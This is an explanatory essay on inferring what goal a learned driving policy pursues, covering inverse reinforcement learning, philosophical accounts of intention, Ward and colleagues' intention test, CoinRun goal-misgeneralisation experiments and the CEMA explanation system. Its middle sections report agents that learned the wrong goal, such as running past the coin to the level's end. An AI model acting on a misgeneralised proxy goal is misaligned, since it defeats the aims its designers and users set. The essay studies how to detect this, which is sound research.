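(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward in each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total reward from each state under the observed policy, with later rewards discounted by γ.

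An invented car with only two states shows how little this condition rules out. The car is either in line with a hole (state 1) or 0.60 m to the left and clear of it (state 2), and at each step it can choose either line. It always chooses the left one. If the rewards in the two states are r₁ and r₂, the expected totals are

V₁ = r₁ + γr₂/(1 − γ)

V₂ = r₂/(1 − γ)

The behaviour is optimal if V₁ ≤ V₂, which simplifies to r₁ ≤ r₂. The reward pairs (r₁, r₂) = (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−100, 5) all fit. So does (0, 0), because every behaviour is equally good if nothing earns a reward.

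The meaning of state 2 is also ambiguous. A reward for being on the left line could be a reward for keeping the wheels out of the hole, for driving where a human would, or for being further from the kerb.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the example, the margin is r₂ − r₁, so if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method gives r₁ = −1 and r₂ = 1. It reaches a single answer by breaking ties, without further evidence about the car.

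Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Watching the car on more varied roads can remove much of the rest. If the hole is on the left line instead, a car that protects its wheels will take the right line, and a car that keeps away from the kerb will drive into the hole. But this reasoning assumes that the car always does what is best for its aim.

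### When the agent makes mistakes

Suppose a policy clips the edge of the hole on one pass in ten. It may aim to miss the hole but steer imprecisely, or it may steer precisely but aim to move left as little as possible, even if that means sometimes clipping the edge.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't settle such questions, even with a preference for simple explanations. They write about human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so more observation would not help. The argument then has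 four premises:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do.
2. Some empty explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward for doing whatever π does. A third reverses both parts of the second. A program for π needs only a few extra lines to become any of these, and every explanation that fits must be able to produce π.
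3. Reversing the signs of both parts of any explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A car that seeks out holes but gets everything backwards behaves exactly like a car that avoids them.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones.

If all four are true, a search for the simplest explanation will tend to return an empty one and can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The observer then needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as how rational the agent is.

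The first three premises have short proofs if the programming language used to measure simplicity can briefly express operations such as "reverse the sign". The fourth is a conjecture with informal support. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reasonable account of a person would have to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

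Those points show that a reasonable explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If a person's behaviour comes from goals and planning, the shortest program for it might contain both. The empty explanations would then have to contain that program too, which would make them slightly longer than the reasonable one. A critic can also object that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. "The laws of nature are a list of everything that happens" is an equally empty explanation, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories.

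This weakens the fourth premise but not the third. The reversed explanation may be a few symbols longer, but a different programming language could easily cancel that difference.

An investigator can examine a driving policy's weights and training data as well as its behaviour. Searching the network might reveal a quantity that tracks where the wheels will go. But the investigator can't call that quantity part of a goal, rather than part of a forecast, without assuming something about what goals look like in a network.

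The problem is also less serious for cars than for people. All the explanations that fit π predict the same behaviour on every road, so predicting the next swerve doesn't require choosing between them. The choice matters for serving the agent's goals and correcting its errors, but engineers judge a car by their own standard, and by that standard clipping a hole is an error whatever the policy's aim was.

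An investigator who wants to infer the aim should state the assumption behind the inference. One possible assumption is that the policy steers as accurately near holes as elsewhere. Under that assumption, if the policy normally stays within 0.05 m of its planned path but clips the hole by 0.15 m, imprecise steering is an unlikely explanation, and an aim that tolerates some knocks becomes more likely.

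### What intention could mean for a policy

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reasons for which people act are also causes of their actions. A driver may move left with two reasons in mind, wanting to avoid a hole and to give a neighbour room. If only the wish to avoid the hole caused the movement, that was the reason for which the driver acted.

Davidson later saw that a reason can cause an action without making it intentional. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish causes the fall, which fulfils it, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

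A policy could contain something similar. Suppose a pothole's broken rim distorts the policy's estimate of where the lane is, and the error always moves the car 0.60 m to the left. A hole in the path of the right wheels then causes a swerve that happens to save them. An investigator can expose this by putting a hole in the path of the left wheels instead. A policy that protects the car's wheels should move right or brake, but this one will still move left, perhaps steering the right wheels towards the hole.

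In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what serves those desires. If the predictions are reliable and simpler descriptions don't do as well, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought mattered, whatever kind of inner cause produces its behaviour. For a car, the question is whether "it wants to keep its wheels out of holes" predicts its behaviour on new roads better than "it moves left when it detects a dark rim".

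Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal definition that an experiment can test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

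E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as under π]

where U is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are for it, and E is the average over chance events. Y must also contain nothing superfluous, so no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition.

Suppose an invented policy loses 10 units of utility for hitting the hole and 1 for leaving the middle of the lane. Swerving then has a utility of −1 and going straight has −10. If going straight were certain to keep the wheels safe, its utility would be 0, higher than swerving's, so the policy intends to keep the wheels safe. Swerving also brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. If going straight also brought the car closer, its utility would still be −10, so getting closer to the traffic is only a side effect.

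Including several outcomes in Y also handles overdetermination. Either the pothole or the neighbouring car is enough to make Policy B swerve, so an investigator has to guarantee both that the wheels are safe and that the gap is kept before the swerve stops. If the swerve then stops, the definition counts both outcomes as intended.

Nobody can directly read the utilities of a learned policy, so Ward and colleagues add a version that depends only on behaviour. An investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's choice changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it under every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains. A driving policy meets these conditions at best roughly. The researchers also acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems that merely adapt.

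A test that Ward and colleagues ran on the language model GPT-4 shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added a sentence stating that the user already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. The researchers added the sentence to make that outcome already true, but they also changed the information in the prompt. They suggest that the sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 favour caution over helpfulness.

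### Covering the pothole

An investigator can apply this test to a swerve by covering the pothole with a steel plate strong enough to carry the car. Driving straight is then safe for the wheels, so a policy that swerves to protect them should stop swerving. This prediction holds only if the policy can recognise that the plate is safe to drive over, which the investigator can check by placing the same plate on sound road.

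But a solid plate also hides the hole, so a policy that moves left whenever it detects a hole would go nearly straight, even if its response has nothing to do with the wheels. An open steel grating avoids this problem because it supports the car and leaves the hole visible. The results in this table are invented, and the neighbouring car is absent throughout.

| Scene | Policy that protects its wheels | Policy that reacts to the sight of a hole |
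|---|---|---|
| Open hole | 0.57 m | 0.57 m |
| Solid plate over the hole | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Solid plate on sound road | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Solid plate beside the open hole | 0.56 m | 0.57 m |
| Grating over the hole | 0.11 m | 0.54 m |
| Grating on sound road | 0.10 m | 0.09 m |

Both policies move 0.10 m when there is a plate, wherever it lies, so they are responding to the plate and not to the hole beneath it. Both still swerve when the plate lies beside the hole, so the plate doesn't suppress swerving by distracting them. The two policies behave differently only when the grating covers the hole.

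Even the grating test can't rule out copying, because human drivers would probably drive over a sturdy grating, and so would a policy that copies them. To rule it out, the investigator needs a place like the manhole cover, where a policy that protects the wheels would take a different path from a human driver.

Now suppose the car still moves 0.57 m with the grating in place. This null result doesn't prove that the policy has no aim, because there are several other explanations:

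- The policy doesn't recognise the grating as safe. It would then swerve for the grating on sound road too.
- It recognises gratings in general, but not when there is a hole underneath. The investigator can test this with shallow holes, or with gratings over ordinary drains.
- The swerve serves another aim, such as keeping clear of something else in the scene, and the investigator has to secure that outcome instead.
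- Two aims are each enough to produce the swerve, as with Policy B, so the investigator has to secure both.
- The policy has a fixed response to holes that no change in the outcome affects.

The first two are failures of recognition. Ward and colleagues discuss a standard example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a policy that has no information that the grating will hold may swerve to protect wheels that are already safe. An investigator should therefore rule out the other explanations before concluding that the response is fixed.

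### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known experiment on what an agent does when two possible goals call for different behaviour uses a game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run through two-dimensional levels full of obstacles and enemies. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

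The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Causal confusion, by contrast, often shows up as clumsy behaviour.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that such a small advantage could come simply from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, so it may not reflect even a weak tendency to seek coins.

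The agents' goal could have been either "run to the right" or "run to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it, which supports "run to the right". But the training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, which supports "run to the wall" rather than a goal of reaching the coin.

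In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. The training reward had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* tried a different remedy, an agent called ACE that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information, and reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal.

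Ward and colleagues used these agents to illustrate their test. With a coin directly in front of it, the standard agent keeps running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent with more varied training takes the coin and no longer heads for the end, so it intended to get the coin.

These agents played games and learned from rewards, so we can't assume that a 2% share of unusual recordings would be enough for a car. But the cause of the problem, two goals that coincide throughout training, is the same as for the wheel-protecting and copying policies. The corresponding remedy is to include roads where the path humans usually take differs from the one that is safer for the wheels, with labels that reward the safer path.

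### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it has no coherent goal there. To tell this from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ, using a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule d:

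p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the observer's prior probability for each reward or rule. If the first total is larger, the path looks goal-directed. The researchers tested this on a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal.

| Behaviour | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 0.9999 |
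| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts from a new position | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The measure clearly separates the two failures. It gives the agents with the wrong goal and the right goal the same score, as it should, because it measures only whether an agent has a goal.

Using this method on a car would be much harder. On the grid, the researchers could list every possible goal, but nobody has such a list for driving. If a list for driving left out "do what humans do", the copying policy might look as if it is protecting its wheels, or as if it has no goal. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that choosing sensible prior probabilities for the goals is generally hard.

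### Explaining a manoeuvre by its goal

Some driving systems do have explicit goals. IGP2, a planner for self-driving cars, simulates possible manoeuvres and chooses according to a reward with named parts: the time to the destination, collisions, acceleration along and across the road, and whether the car reaches its goal. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called CEMA that explains IGP2's decisions in sentences. It works in three steps:

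1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued, with other vehicles following different likely paths.
3. It compares the simulations in which the car makes the manoeuvre with those in which it doesn't.

To find the purpose, CEMA compares the average of each part of the reward between the two groups and selects the part that differs most. To find the triggers, it fits a statistical model that predicts the manoeuvre from features of the other vehicles' behaviour, such as slowing down or turning, and ranks those features by their weight. In one scenario, another car cuts in and brakes before a right turn, and the IGP2 car changes lanes. CEMA explains that the IGP2 car changes lanes to reach its goal sooner, and that it does so because the other car is slower and will decelerate and turn right.

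In four simulated scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations from the paper that introduced IGP2. That paper and the CEMA paper share an author. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which produced 180 features to choose from. Its ranking of causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate forecasts of the other vehicles.

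In the user study, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and wrote 408 explanations, of which the researchers discarded 26 as empty. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human ones scored 0.16 points lower on average. The paper gives a p-value of 0.21 for this difference, but the estimate and its standard error of 0.08 imply about 0.05. When the researchers didn't highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Seeing explanations also led to a small but statistically significant increase of 0.11 points in ratings of trust in self-driving cars.

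The raters therefore judged CEMA's explanations to be about as good as those of people with no special knowledge of the planner. The ratings don't show that the explanations were true. CEMA's access to the reward that IGP2 actually uses is better evidence of that.

A learned policy usually has no such list of rewards, but an investigator could supply one and run the same calculation. Suppose that, in 100 simulations, swerving improves the score for wheel damage by 3.9 points and worsens the score for comfort by 0.5. CEMA's method would then give protecting the wheels as the purpose. But it would give the same answer for the copying policy, because copying a human swerve protects the wheels just as well. With a supplied reward, the calculation shows what the swerve achieves. To find out what the swerve was for, the investigator still needs a case like the grating or the manhole cover.

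Counterfactual simulation can be useful without a reward function. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) uses it to look for causal links between road users, and tests three versions on 3,396 scenes of real driving. Such links can show that one car affected another, but not what either driver was trying to do.

### The case for dispositions only

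A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that a learned policy has aims. On this view, the policy has only dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, as glass tends to break when hit. The policy moves 0.57 m for an open hole and 0.11 m for a hole under a grating. To the sceptic, "It protects its wheels" loosely summarises many such facts, and people may read more into it than the tests support. Ward and colleagues cite a similar warning from Murray Shanahan about applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems.

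CoinRun supports the sceptic. An observer who saw only the training levels would have inferred that the agent was aiming for the coin, and would have mispredicted its behaviour once the coin moved. The mismatch with the critic also suggests that a network may have no single aim. In driving, PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks outside its lane. A list of its reactions to cones would have described that behaviour better than any sensible aim.

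An investigator can use an aim, but not a list of past reactions, to predict what a policy will do in a new scene. If the policy aims to protect the car's wheels, it should move right for a hole on the left, go straight over a hole between the wheels, and brake for a hole that spans the whole lane. The investigator can write these predictions down before running the tests. If they all come true in scenes unlike the training data, the aim adds information that the list lacked.

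A sceptic can still call the result a more general disposition rather than an aim, and for most engineering purposes the choice of word doesn't matter. Both sides can agree on which situations the description should cover. If the policy passes the first two tests but drives into the lane-wide hole without braking, "it protects its wheels" is too broad. The investigator should report that it steers round holes when there is room.
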